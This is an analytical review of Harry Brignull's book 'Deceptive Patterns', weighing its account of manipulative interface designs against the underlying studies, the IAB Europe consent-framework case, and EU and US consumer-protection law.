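# Harry Brignull's "Deceptive Patterns" (2023): its arguments and reception

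## The book and its account of how deceptive designs work

*Deceptive Patterns* (2023), by the British designer Harry Brignull, is about websites and apps that trick or pressure people into spending money, entering contracts or handing over personal data. Brignull has a PhD in cognitive science and has worked for Spotify, the Telegraph newspaper and HMRC, the UK tax authority. In 2010 he coined the term "dark pattern" for such designs. He registered darkpatterns.org, a site for naming and shaming them, on 28 July that year, according to Wikipedia's *Dark pattern*. He has since served as an expert witness in several lawsuits, including Nichols v. Noom, which ended in a $56 million settlement. This work has given him access to company data that few outsiders see, but also a professional stake in the idea that these designs should be challenged in court.

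The book appears to be self-published, since its publisher, Testimonium Ltd, is also the affiliation Brignull gives in *Exploring Deceptive Patterns*, a lab study he wrote with Marzieh Jamalifard and Tony Russell-Rose. The book is free to read on his website, deceptive.design. Its six parts cover the design industry, the strategies behind deceptive designs, the types of deceptive design, the harms they cause, attempts to eliminate them (mainly through law), and the future, including AI.

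In design, a pattern is a reusable solution to a common problem, such as the sign-in box. In 2010, Brignull defined a dark pattern as "a user interface that has been carefully crafted to ...". One early example is a Wired magazine sign-up form on which ticking a box accepted marketing in one row and refused it in the next. Brignull calls the definition a little out of date in the opening part of the book, *Diving into the world of deception*. The phrase "carefully crafted" is hard to reconcile with his own remark that some deceptive patterns are profitable accidents.

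Brignull dropped the word "dark" on the advice of the World Wide Web Foundation's Tech Policy Design Lab, to avoid language that might reinforce harmful stereotypes. "Deceptive pattern" is his shorthand for "deceptive or manipulative pattern", since some designs, such as nagging, wear people down without misleading them. He explains in *A primer on design industry terminology* that lawyers have reasons to keep "dark". EU law defines "dark pattern", and "deceptive" already has a narrow technical meaning in the statute that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces.

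### Strategies, types and harms

Brignull's psychology starts from bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people muddle through with limited knowledge and ability to compute. Most psychologists study these limits in order to help people, but a business can use the same findings to steer them. In *From homo economicus to homo manipulable*, Brignull proposes the name *homo manipulable* for people as such a business sees them.

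Colin Gray's team at Purdue University had already sorted dark patterns into five strategies. Brignull expands their list to eight in *Exploitative strategies*, each named for what it exploits or does:

- Perception. The sign-up page for TurboTax, Intuit's tax software, had small, faint text under a large "Create Account" button. Anyone who clicked the button gave up the right to take Intuit to court.
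- Comprehension. Crypto trading apps use impenetrable jargon, explain very little and let people make risky trades anyway.
- Decision-making. A checkbox comes already ticked, and most people leave it alone.
- Expectations. In the 2013 game Flappy Bird, a "rate" button took the place of the "play" button after a player died, so players who wanted another go landed on the review page.
- Resource depletion and pressure. A cookie dialog makes opting out so laborious that people give in.
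- Forcing and blocking. A shop makes customers register an account before they can pay.
- Emotion. To decline a fitness course, the user has to click "No thanks, I want to be unhealthy."
- Addiction. Infinite scroll and autoplay feed a habit that becomes hard to break.

These are overlapping descriptions more than separate mechanisms. A single cookie banner can hide the refusal button (perception), preselect consent (decision-making) and put refusal behind several screens (depletion). The evidence for them is uneven. For perception, Brignull has data from a real page. In *Exploiting perceptual vulnerabilities*, he reports that fewer than 0.55% of TurboTax users clicked the relevant link over four months of 2019. For emotion, his main study is an experiment in which no one used an interface. Its 122 participants saw a fearful or a hopeful advertisement about obesity and then said whether they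 would eat a dessert.

The strategies describe human weaknesses. To classify the designs themselves, Brignull borrows seven categories from Arunesh Mathur and colleagues, who crawled about 11,000 shopping websites in 2019. The categories are sneaking (slipping in costs or subscriptions), urgency (countdown timers), misdirection, social proof (messages about what other customers do), scarcity (low-stock warnings), obstruction (making it hard to cancel) and forced action (compulsory registration). Because the list was drawn from online shops, infinite scroll has no obvious place in it.

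He then sorts the damage into three levels: individuals, groups in society and the marketplace. In *Harm to individuals* he counts lost money and time, contracts entered unknowingly, lost privacy, distress, and lost freedom of thought. A survey of over 2,000 British adults by the charity Citizens Advice put the cost of unwanted subscriptions at £50 to £100 a year for those affected. In *Harm to groups in society* he argues that deceptive patterns exploit cognitive limits, so they do most harm to people with little time, little schooling or limited fluency in the language. Jamalifard and colleagues, however, cite a 2023 study by Zac and others which concluded that everyone is susceptible. Both claims could be true, but they suggest different remedies, since special protection for vulnerable groups does little for everyone else.

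### The bias studies

The book's main scientific chapter, *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, covers the cognitive biases that designers exploit. It starts with the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preset option. Brignull's main example is Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's 2003 comparison of organ donation across countries. In countries where citizens had to sign up as donors, effective consent ranged from 4.25% in Denmark to 27.5% in the Netherlands. It was 85.9% in Sweden and 99.98% in Austria, where the state presumed consent unless citizens objected. Brignull suggests that people keep defaults because they don't know they can change them, because changing them takes effort, and because a default can look like official advice or like what everyone else does.

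He also reports a caveat from the economist Richard Thaler. When someone dies, hospital staff usually ask the family, and presumed consent often has no effect because there is no record of what the person wanted. The large gap in formal consent therefore overstates the difference in actual donations. This caveat weakens Brignull's own case less than the case for presumed consent, because when a box is ticked, tracking follows without anyone consulting the family.

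His second default study is much closer to his subject. In January 2022 Chile's consumer protection agency, SERNAC, showed visitors to its website one of six cookie banners, chosen at random. More than 70,000 people took part. Brignull writes that turning cookies off by default raised the refusal rate by 86 percentage points, but the figures in SERNAC's *Policy Paper on Cookies Consent Requests* (2022) show a difference of 81 points. They come from two banners that were identical except for the default. 86.72% of people left optional cookies off when that was the default, while 5.60% refused them when they were on by default.

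The figure of 86 comes from a comparison with a banner that had only an "accept all" button and kept its settings at the bottom of the privacy policy, so more than the default changed. Later, in the chapter on individual harm, Brignull gives 94 points for the same study and attributes it to "simply changing the default option". This is a worse error, because the 94 comes from a banner that also replaced the "accept" button with a "reject" button.

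None of this justifies preset consent, since 81 points is still a very large effect. But if people accept cookies because the switch was on, then people who refuse because it was off have not made much of a choice either. SERNAC measured how far a default can push people, not what they would have wanted after some thought. The agency also found that explaining what cookies are did not help, and the share of people who opened the settings fell slightly, from just over 6% to 5.52%.

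On pricing, Brignull cites an experiment by Dan Ariely, who wrote *Predictably Irrational*. Ariely showed 100 students three ways to subscribe to The Economist: web only for $59, print only for $125, and print plus web, also for $125. Nobody chose print alone, 16 chose the web and 84 chose the bundle. When another 100 students saw the same page without the print-only offer, only 32 chose the bundle. The print-only offer is a decoy that makes the bundle look better by comparison. At these rates, 100 subscribers would pay $11,444 with the decoy on the page and $8,012 without it.

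Brignull classes the decoy effect under anchoring and framing, though psychologists usually treat it as a separate bias. The larger problem is that the students only stated a preference and spent no money. It is also debatable whether the page deceives anyone, since every price is true and all the offers are visible.

Social proof is the tendency to do what others do, and here the book probably misreads its evidence. Researchers working with HMRC sent reminders to 100,000 late taxpayers, with one of five added messages. Brignull's table gives these "response rates", meaning payment within 23 days:

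| Message in the letter | Figure |
|---|---|
| Nine out of ten people pay on time | 1.3% |
| Nine out of ten people in the UK pay on time | 2.1% |
| The same, plus: you are in the very small minority who have not paid | 5.1% |
| Paying tax means we all gain from public services | 1.6% |
| Not paying tax means we all lose out on public services | 1.6% |

The HMRC figures in Brignull's table make far better sense as percentage-point gains over a standard letter, for which the table has no row. If they were payment rates, barely one in a hundred taxpayers who got the weakest message would have paid within three weeks, which is hard to believe. Elsewhere in the book, Brignull reports that 14.7% of people paid after a plain letter about money owed to an Australian government department. If the HMRC figures are gains, the best message added about five points to the standard letter's payment rate.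 That is a good result for two sentences, but the table makes it look as if people who got the best message were nearly four times as likely to pay as people who got the weakest. The plainest appeal to social proof came last, behind both messages about public services. The most effective message was closer to shaming people, because it told them they were in the minority.

### Experiments on deceptive interfaces

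Apart from the Chilean banner study, these studies establish that a bias exists, but not whether a given deceptive design works or how well. To measure that, researchers have to test different versions of the design on people.

In a 2021 study with 3,932 participants, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz found that dark patterns increased sign-ups to a service. Hidden subscriptions were among the most effective. Brignull uses the study mainly for its finding that less-educated people were significantly more susceptible to mild dark patterns. This is his best support for the claim about vulnerable groups, but it does not show that education protects people against aggressive dark patterns.

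Most other experiments concern cookie banners. Nataliia Bielova, a privacy researcher, notes that most of these had only 20 to 200 participants per banner and used statistical tests that make them hard to compare. Brignull relies on one of the smallest, in which Nouwens and colleagues (2020) tested 40 people and found that removing "reject all" from the first screen raised consent by up to 23 percentage points.

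A much larger field experiment provides a check on that figure. For *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recruited 563 US adults to install a browser extension that replaced websites' cookie banners with one of six designs. The participants first visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. The extension passed their choices on to each site wherever it could, so the choices had real effects.

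Hiding "reject all" behind a settings button cut refusals by about three quarters on the assigned sites (17.8 percentage points, from a base of 24%) and about two thirds in ordinary browsing (9.4 points, from a base of 14%). Consent rose by only 8 points on the assigned sites and 5 in ordinary browsing, because the rest of those who would have refused closed the banner or chose cookies by category. The book's figure of 23 points is probably far too high for everyday use.

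Purely visual changes had little effect. Putting "accept all" at the top raised acceptance by at most 3.8 percentage points, and greying out the other buttons had no detectable further effect. In Chile, SERNAC found a swing from 94% acceptance to 67% refusal between two banners with different buttons. One had "accept" but no "reject", and the other had the reverse. SERNAC attributes the swing to "aesthetic manipulation", but leaving out a button is a form of obstruction. In both experiments, it mattered which options people could reach in one click.

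The evidence is weaker for Brignull's emphasis on colour and contrast, at least for buttons that people can see anyway. Faint text that hides a contract term is a different case. In an eye-tracking study by Jamalifard and colleagues, ten students took 5.4 seconds on average to look at the terms on Facebook's sign-up page, which has no checkbox for them, and 1.2 seconds on Salesforce's, which does. The result fits the TurboTax story, but it is weak evidence because the study had only ten participants and the two websites differ in many other ways.

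Farronato and colleagues also found, less comfortably for the book, that with all options in plain view and no nudge, 65% of people accepted all cookies on the assigned sites and 61% did so in ordinary browsing. Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, likewise found that most of their 228 participants agreed to everything, whichever dark pattern they saw. Much of the consent that websites collect therefore isn't caused by a deceptive design on the page, though some of it may be habit formed by earlier banners. Farronato and colleagues estimate that the best site-by-site banner for consumers shows every option clearly and treats closing it as consent. A single browser setting would be far better, because it saves people time. These estimates come from an economic model that leaves out how one person's data affects others, so a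 privacy advocate need not accept them. But they do show that a default of "yes" can't be considered harmful without some evidence about what people want.

Overall, the direct experiments support the book's central claim that interface design changes what people agree to. The evidence is strongest for designs that hide information or obstruct users who try to leave. It is weaker for the idea that every bias in the psychology textbook has a powerful effect when used in an interface.

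### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Designers often ask Brignull for a rule that separates honest persuasion from exploitation. In *Drawing a line between persuasion and manipulation*, he answers that no single line exists. Outright lies are easy to recognise, but most deceptive patterns mislead by omission or ambiguity, and these range from mild to severe. A design can also manipulate people without deceiving them, for instance by making them feel ashamed. Brignull draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who doubts that manipulation has necessary and sufficient conditions. Sunstein considers manipulation easier to accept when people have consented to it or know that someone is trying to influence them.

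Definitions also vary in the research literature. In *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, Mathur and colleagues (2021) compared 19 definitions from papers, laws and official reports. Ten didn't mention benefit or harm, and eight left out the designer's role. They also questioned the word "tricks" in Brignull's original wording, asking what counts as a trick.

Brignull gives practical advice rather than drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable design. He tells readers to make no false claims, know their local law, avoid anything that resembles the patterns in the book, and do research to find likely harms before they happen.

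A designer who puts Ariely's decoy on a pricing page makes no false claim and probably breaks no law. Whether the decoy harms a customer who pays $66 more for the bundle depends on how much that customer values print, which the designer doesn't know. Only the advice about resemblance gives the designer an answer, and only because Brignull happened to include the decoy in his book.

Knowledge of the law is also of limited help to designers. Brignull was an expert witness in the TurboTax case, and in March 2020 a federal judge agreed with his analysis of the faint text. An appeals court later reversed the decision, as he acknowledges in an endnote. If judges can disagree about one sign-up page, a designer with a deadline will struggle to apply the law. Designers also can't avoid influencing users altogether, since every checkbox, for example, has to start out either ticked or empty. Brignull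 writes in *Concluding thoughts* that designers should think of all interface design as persuasion, because giving one feature prominence takes it from another.

That leaves harm as the criterion, but Brignull admits that judging a design by its outcome suits investigators better than designers who want to do right beforehand. He reasonably calls for research, but doesn't say what to measure. Farronato and colleagues come close to a usable test. They asked participants what happens when they close a cookie banner without choosing, and 52.2% wrongly believed that this rejects cookies. On most US sites, it accepts them. Before launching a design, a designer could similarly ask a few dozen people what they had just agreed to. Wrong answers would reveal the deception in the Wired form, the TurboTax terms and most hidden subscriptions. They wouldn't reveal obstruction or nagging, because the victims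 of those understand what is happening. For those, the designer could compare the number of steps it takes to say no and to say yes, though neither test would detect the decoy.

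## Why deceptive patterns spread and why voluntary restraint fails

Brignull admits that when he started in 2010 he was "a little naive". He thought that naming and shaming companies might get rid of deceptive patterns, or that a code of ethics might at least persuade designers to use fewer of them. In *The rise of deceptive patterns* he writes that the problem has since grown much worse, and he blames how companies now measure and reward their work.

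### How a deceptive design wins

Brignull's explanation resembles natural selection, in that deceptive patterns can spread without anyone intending harm. It starts with cheap tracking. Before the internet, a shop that wanted to study its customers had to pay someone to watch them and take notes. A website owner only has to add a snippet of code to record what every visitor does.

Cheap tracking makes A/B tests easy. Software shows two versions of a page to random groups of visitors and measures which has the higher conversion rate, the share of visitors who do what the business wants. In Brignull's example, one version reads "20 other people are looking at this item" and the other reads "Only 2 items left in stock". The company learns which message sells more, but not whether either is true or whether the buyers were glad afterwards.

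Brignull argues that deceptive designs tend to outperform honest ones because they can win conversions through both persuasion and deception. Suppose a page makes the case for a newsletter and then shows a box that is already ticked. Some visitors are persuaded and leave the box ticked. Others aren't persuaded but don't notice the box, so they get the newsletter too, and the company counts both groups as conversions. Managers reward staff for conversions with bonuses and promotions, and some companies dismiss the lowest scorers. An employee whose visa or healthcare depends on the job will find it hard to argue against the deceptive version. Competitors then copy the design because it makes money and brings no penalty.

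This explains how a company can end up deceiving people without deciding to. But Brignull gives no data on how often the deceptive version wins. The cookie-banner experiment by Farronato and colleagues suggests that this depends on the trick, since hiding a button mattered far more than changing its colour. The problem also lies more in what the company chooses to count than in the test. If it counted refunds and complaints, some deceptive designs would lose. Obstruction might still win, because a customer who can't find the cancel button looks the same in the data as one who chose to stay.

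Some independent evidence suggests that designers copy deceptive patterns from one another. Sánchez Chamorro, Bongard-Blanchy and Koenig (2023), in *Ethical Tensions in UX Design Practice*, asked 22 design professionals to create a newsletter sign-up for a fictitious charity or fashion retailer, then discussed the results with them in eight groups. One participant said that the designs they saw most often elsewhere were the ones sure to work on 20 or 30 per cent of users. Designs also spread through shared software. Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020), in *Circumvention by design*, found many Scandinavian news outlets using the same third-party cookie notice. A publisher that installs such a product adopts its deceptive patterns without having to test them.

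### Five remedies that Brignull finds insufficient

In *Our attempts so far have not been successful*, Brignull reviews the alternatives to law. Professional bodies such as the ACM (computing) and the UXPA (user experience design) have codes of ethics that forbid deceptive patterns directly or indirectly, but the tech industry generally ignores them. Some companies use ethical language to hide deception, writing "We care about your privacy" just above a dialog that tricks people into giving it up. Codes could gain legal force through the "professional diligence" test in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, but Brignull says this hasn't happened yet.

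Brignull argues that education has also failed to stop deceptive patterns, which have spread even though design courses have taught ethics and user-centred methods for years. He sees bright patterns, templates meant to treat users fairly, as more educational material for people who already have textbooks, bootcamps and an ISO standard. He thinks making these templates compulsory everywhere would immediately stop innovation, so he would require them only at high-risk moments, as regulators already do with the standard documents for mortgages.

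Naming and shaming works only on the tricks that people notice. Many victims never find out that they paid for an add-on, and others blame themselves or can't be bothered to complain about a few dollars. Brignull considers complaints useful because they can still attract regulators and law firms, but he thinks they are too weak. He thinks lobbyists like industry self-regulation because it lets companies make superficial gestures while continuing the profitable practices.

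Brignull's case against naming and shaming is the strongest of these, because it explains which designs escape and why. He argues against codes and education mostly by pointing out that deceptive patterns are still common, but that doesn't show how common they would be without those measures. The same reasoning would count against the law. In July 2019, more than a year after the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, began to apply, Soe and colleagues examined 300 cookie notices from news sites and magazines and judged that every one used dark patterns.

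The focus groups give him more direct support. The designers valued transparency and users' autonomy, and said they would never want to knowingly design a dark pattern. But they held the client responsible for the result, and thought they could avoid such work only by choosing their employer carefully or turning it down. One freelancer explained that designers end up accepting some things because "we need to eat", a problem that more education won't solve.

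Profit alone doesn't explain why they compromised their principles, though. Of the groups working for the charity, only one considered whether it was manipulating people. One designer said that a "mega massive button" would not be a dark pattern if it served an organisation trying to save the planet. The study was small and the assignments were invented, so it can't show how often designers compromise their principles in real jobs.

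Advocates of fair patterns see a bigger role for design. Lechevalier (2024), in *Towards an Empowerment-Based Regulation of Dark Patterns*, a working paper produced with the fair-design advocates Amurabi and FairPatterns, argues that the law "cannot act alone" because lawmakers don't fully understand the practices, the people who have to follow the law find it hard to read, and there are limits to what regulators can do. Lechevalier is not replying to Brignull, and their views are closer than they sound. Lechevalier wants states to involve designers in regulation, and Brignull accepts compulsory templates in a few risky situations. Cookie banners look like a good candidate for a template, since the question is much the same on every site and there is little innovation to protect.

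### The advertising industry's consent standard

Brignull's main example in arguing against self-regulation is the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), the advertising industry's standard for asking Europeans whether companies may track them. IAB Europe, a trade association whose members stand to profit when people say yes, wrote the framework. The book dates it to 2017, but work on it only began that year. According to Rijo's *Explaining consent management platform* (2026), more than 70 member companies took part, and IAB Europe launched the first version on 25 April 2018, a month before the GDPR became applicable.

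A website that uses the framework normally gets its cookie pop-up from a specialist company, known as a consent management platform. The platform records the visitor's choices in a line of code called the TC String. Advertising companies read the string when they bid in an automated auction to show that visitor an advertisement.

These platforms promise legal compliance, but they also compete on how many people they can get to agree. Brignull quotes research by Cristiana Santos and colleagues, who found the platform OneTrust selling the selection process described above as a feature, offering to "leverage A/B testing to maximize engagement, opt-ins and ad revenue".

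Brignull illustrates the result with a HuffPost consent screen, captured by Soe and colleagues, that complied with version 1 of the framework. The first screen had a prominent green "I agree" button and a white "Learn More" button. Clicking "Learn More" opened a second screen with another green "I agree" button and a white "Manage partners" button. The third screen listed hundreds of companies. To refuse, the visitor had to expand each entry and switch it off individually, and the "I agree" button was still at the bottom.

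The Belgian Data Protection Authority (2022) ruled on version 2 of IAB Europe's framework. Brignull writes that it found the HuffPost example to breach the GDPR, but it did not rule on HuffPost's screen. It found that IAB Europe had no legal basis for processing the TC String, that people's consent was not specific or informed enough, and that nothing reliably stopped a platform from faking consent. It also noted that the framework set only minimum requirements for the pop-ups and gave the platforms wide discretion. IAB Europe's rules therefore left room for HuffPost's design without requiring it.

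The Belgian Data Protection Authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and ordered it, among other things, to prevent platforms from ticking consent by default. The book adds that IAB Europe had to delete any illegally gathered data, which overstates the order. The authority said it could not make IAB Europe remove all existing TC Strings, because the association no longer controlled them. The deletion order covered only data that IAB Europe still held from a discontinued form of consent.

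Brignull makes a bigger mistake in the chronology. He presents version 2 as a response to the fine and to complaints from the privacy group noyb, but IAB Europe (2019) announced it on 21 August 2019, almost two and a half years before the fine. The correct order makes the industry look worse, because version 2 was the version that the Belgian authority found unlawful. It followed a 12-month review and nine meetings with data protection authorities, and 55 organisations and 10 national associations took part in the work. IAB Europe's chief executive was confident that it addressed all the feedback from regulators.

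IAB Europe appealed, and the case went to the EU's Court of Justice. In March 2024 the court held that the TC String can be personal data and that IAB Europe can share legal responsibility for recording people's choices. As Hogan Lovells explain, this responsibility does not automatically extend to what other companies then do with the data.

The Belgian Market Court applied that ruling on 14 May 2025. It annulled the original decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the infringements and the fine, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025). The complainants' lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, object to the word "annulled" because the court struck out only three points and corrected two of them itself. Tar reported in *Belgian ruling on IAB Europe's adtech consent framework divides opinion* (2025) that both sides claimed victory.

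In January 2026 the same court annulled the authority's approval of IAB Europe's plan to fix the framework. IAB Europe (2026) reports that the plan assumed too broad a responsibility for the association, and that the authority had failed to hear the association's side first. The authority therefore has to decide again. Nearly eight years after the launch, the courts had confirmed that version 2 broke the law, but there was no valid decision on how to fix it.

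The framework has kept growing, from 420 registered advertising companies in May 2020 to 744 in June 2021 and 953 in October 2026, according to the Belgian decision and Rijo (2026), in *Global Vendor List*. It has also become less voluntary. Since January 2024, publishers have needed a Google-certified consent platform to show Google's advertisements in the European Economic Area or the UK.

### How much one case can prove

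The TCF shows that self-regulation can fail, but it was an unusually hard test because the industry's income depended on the rules it was writing. An industry with less to lose might behave better. The framework was also a tool for complying with the GDPR, not pure self-regulation, so its failure also reflects badly on the authorities that were supposed to enforce the GDPR.

Soe and colleagues summarise a study by Nouwens and colleagues of 680 notices from the five most popular consent platforms on leading UK websites. Only 80 met three basic conditions: explicit consent, refusing as easy as accepting, and no boxes ticked in advance. In a separate study of TCF banners, Matte and colleagues found 27 websites that recorded consent even after the user had refused.

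The closest thing to a counterexample is the framework's later history. Version 2.2, released in May 2023, stopped companies from claiming a "legitimate interest" in place of consent to profile people and personalise what they see. As Rijo reports, it also required the first screen to state how many companies were asking for permission. These were improvements, but the Belgian authority had ordered an end to the use of legitimate interest 15 months earlier. IAB Europe likewise announced audits of advertising companies only while the authority was hearing the case against it. The industry changed under legal pressure, as Brignull would predict.

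Google's requirement is a more interesting exception because it shows that a private company can enforce a standard by threatening to cut off revenue. However, the error codes Rijo describes flag problems such as missing parts of the TC String, not whether the pop-up is fair. A proper counterexample would be an industry that gave up a profitable deceptive design without any legal threat, and the history of the TCF contains no such case.

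### The deterrence argument

In *The crucial role of regulation*, Brignull calls deceptive patterns a rational response to a market with too little regulation and enforcement. Chief executives want growth and profit, and if a design trick delivers both at little risk, they have no reason to give it up.

Company lawyers often assess legal risks with a risk matrix, a table that plots the probability of a bad outcome against its severity. A trick that regulators rarely notice and barely punish falls in the green, low-risk corner. Brignull wants enough enforcement to move deceptive patterns into the amber and red areas. Companies also have to see their competitors paying penalties, so that they start to copy each other in avoiding deceptive patterns instead of using them.

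Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a deceptive design earns a company $10 million and the penalty for using it is $50 million. If the chance of a penalty is 2%, the expected cost is $1 million, and the company profits by keeping the design. If the chance rises to 25%, the expected cost is $12.5 million, and the company loses money by keeping it. The break-even point is 20%. A regulator that catches at most 2% of offenders would need a penalty of over $500 million to make the design unprofitable.

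By this measure the TCF fine was small. The maximum was €20 million, and the actual fine was about a tenth of IAB Europe's annual business volume. The Belgian Data Protection Authority estimated that participants' fees would bring in at least €981,600 in 2021. Even if IAB Europe had been certain of getting caught, about three months of those fees would have covered the fine, though not the legal costs or the orders to change the framework. The advertising companies that used the data were not parties to the case and paid none of the fine. Delay weakens deterrence further, since a manager with a quarterly conversion target may have changed jobs long before the courts finish.

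Brignull concedes that risk matrices are most popular in industries such as finance, healthcare and energy, and less so in e-commerce. This is a problem for his argument, because his seven categories of deceptive pattern come from a study of shopping websites. He replies that businesses that ignore legal risks will probably get into trouble eventually, if there are enough regulations. That may be true, but the regulations won't have deterred a company that learns about them only when it receives a penalty.

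He also cites no study of whether enforcement has reduced deceptive patterns, so the argument rests on economic reasoning. Soe and colleagues offer a little evidence of what laws do by themselves. They rechecked their 300 websites in April 2020, three months after California's new privacy law took effect. Three sites had no dark patterns, 16 had removed the notice and two were blocking European visitors. This fits Brignull's view that rules alone change little, but it isn't evidence that fines would do better. To test that, researchers would have to compare how websites change after a penalty with how similar sites outside the regulator's jurisdiction change over the same period.

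Brignull's own contribution to deterrence is a database on his website, deceptive.design. He explains in the *Epilogue* that three legal specialists, Mark Leiser, Cristiana Santos and Kosha Doshi, have joined the site to link each pattern to the laws it breaks and the penalties companies have paid. An employee who could once only warn the boss about bad publicity could now cite specific cases and fines.

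The focus groups give some reason to think this could work. Sánchez Chamorro and colleagues found that data protection law was the only kind of "applied ethics" that seemed to shape the designers' work, although the designers weren't always sure what it meant for their designs. The database could help with that. But a manager who looks up the TCF case there and finds a fine of €250,000 may well decide to keep the design.

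## The laws the book relies on and how enforcement has gone

Brignull's case for legal enforcement depends on what the law already forbids and how hard it is to prove a breach. A hypothetical example shows how the main laws differ. A video service offers a free trial that starts with one click and then becomes a €10-a-month subscription. To cancel, customers have to find a link deep in their account settings and click through six screens of warnings and special offers.

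### European consumer law

The broadest EU law on the subject is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005, which Brignull considers underrated. He sets out its general test in *Legislation in the European Union*. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence, roughly the care people can expect from an honest business, and is likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. A regulator could argue that a careful business lets customers leave about as easily as they joined, and that the six screens keep some of them paying. The regulator would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended this.

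The directive also bans misleading and aggressive practices. The video service misleads people if it hides that the trial becomes a paid subscription. If the terms are clear and only cancelling is difficult, the ban on aggressive practices fits better. Under Article 9, courts must consider any "onerous or disproportionate" barriers to ending a contract. Brignull describes aggressive practices as harassment, coercion and undue influence but omits this passage, which is the closest the directive comes to naming subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

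The directive has a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. These are the easiest cases for a regulator, which only has to show that the company used the practice. Difficult cancellation isn't on the list, so a regulator would have to make the full argument against the video service. Brignull counts 31 banned practices, the number in 2005. A 2019 amendment added four, including fake reviews, and a 2024 directive added a dozen more, mostly about green claims and product durability.

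He also writes that the directive gives no real detail about penalties. That was out of date, because the 2019 amendment requires the maximum fine in coordinated cross-border cases to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this rule is likely to survive the coming reform.

The GDPR matters here only if the service also asks for consent to use personal data. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. King (2025) notes in *Protecting User Autonomy in the Digital Age* that it must also be as easy to withdraw as to give.

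### What the DSA and DMA leave out

In *Changes afoot in the European Union*, Brignull welcomes the Digital Services Act (DSA) because it bans deceptive patterns explicitly, whereas lawyers have to stretch the general concepts of the UCPD and GDPR to cover them. Article 25(1) of the DSA forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Article 25(3) lets the European Commission issue guidelines on specific practices, such as making it harder to end a service than to subscribe.

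Brignull quotes Article 25(1) and 25(3) but omits Article 25(2), which excludes practices that the UCPD or the GDPR already covers. The video service sells to consumers, so the UCPD covers its cancellation process and Article 25 does not apply. Article 25 also applies only to online platforms, and a service that streams only its own films isn't one, because it doesn't publish material for its users.

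Article 25 still covers platform designs that affect other kinds of decision. For example, a marketplace might make it hard for a small business to close its seller account, or a social network might wear down people who try to report illegal content. The UCPD may narrow even this scope. It applies to "transactional decisions", and Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the established interpretation of that term includes the decision to keep using a service. A prompt that keeps people scrolling could then also fall under the UCPD and outside Article 25.

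The designs excluded from the DSA are still illegal under the older laws. But for most of the shopping and cookie tricks in the book, regulators still have to interpret those laws, which Brignull hoped the DSA would make unnecessary, and they can't use the DSA's fines of up to 6% of global turnover. The exclusion is the most serious omission from his legal chapters.

Brignull also wrongly says that the DSA's rules on deceptive patterns would fully apply by June 2023. The first very large platforms had to comply from late August 2023, four months after the Commission designated them, and other platforms had until 17 February 2024.

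The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to "gatekeepers", the companies that control the most important digital services. They must let people end a service "without undue difficulty", and Article 13 forbids them from using interface design to get around their obligations. The DMA would therefore cover the video service only if it belonged to a gatekeeper and formed part of a service the Commission has designated.

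Under Article 3 of the Digital Markets Act, a company meets the gatekeeper thresholds if it passes both a financial test and a user test. It needs either €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover in each of the last three years or a market value of €75 billion, and a core digital service with 45 million monthly EU users and 10,000 business users a year. The Commission can designate a company that misses these thresholds, but only after a market investigation. Brignull instead writes that a company may be a gatekeeper if it has either more than 45 million monthly EU users or more than €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover, a description that could include a large supermarket chain.

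### American law

The FTC relies mainly on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive and unfair business practices. Brignull sets out the tests for each in *Legislation in the United States*. A practice is deceptive if:

- it involves a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead people;
- it would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably;
- the misleading point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's decision.

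A practice is unfair if:

- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury;
- consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

As under the UCPD, a company can break the law by accident. Dickinson (2026) explains in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* that deception depends on a design's likely effect, not the designer's intent. A company that adopts the winning design from an A/B test without asking why it won could therefore be liable if the design won by confusing people.

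If the video service hides the price after the trial, the FTC can challenge that as deception. If the price is clear, customers who struggle through the six screens to cancel understand what is happening, and the FTC may have to prove unfairness instead. Ten dollars a month is a small loss to one person, but the FTC can add up the losses of all the customers. The company would reply that anyone with a little patience can cancel, and that some people welcome the special offers. Brignull quotes Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, who said in 2022 that the agency had used deception more because it was the easier test to meet.

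The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010 makes much of this argument unnecessary. It requires online subscription sellers to disclose the terms clearly before taking payment details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC could challenge the six screens directly under the last requirement, though the statute doesn't define "simple". ROSCA also allows civil penalties for a first offence, which section 5 alone does not.

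California's privacy law bars dark patterns that subvert people's choice to opt out of the sale or sharing of their data, so it would not apply to the subscription itself. The state's Automatic Renewal Law would, because it requires that people who subscribe online be able to cancel online, but Brignull doesn't mention it. CAN-SPAM, the federal law on commercial email, allows companies to send such emails until the recipient opts out, but Brignull wrongly says that it requires them to get consent first.

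### Fortnite and the "alarmist term"

Brignull's main example of American enforcement is the FTC's $245 million settlement with Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, which he describes in *Changes afoot in the United States*. Once a player's card details were saved, a single button press could buy an item without confirmation. Epic ignored warnings from its own staff and more than a million complaints, and refused refunds. At the time, this was the largest settlement in a case about deceptive patterns.

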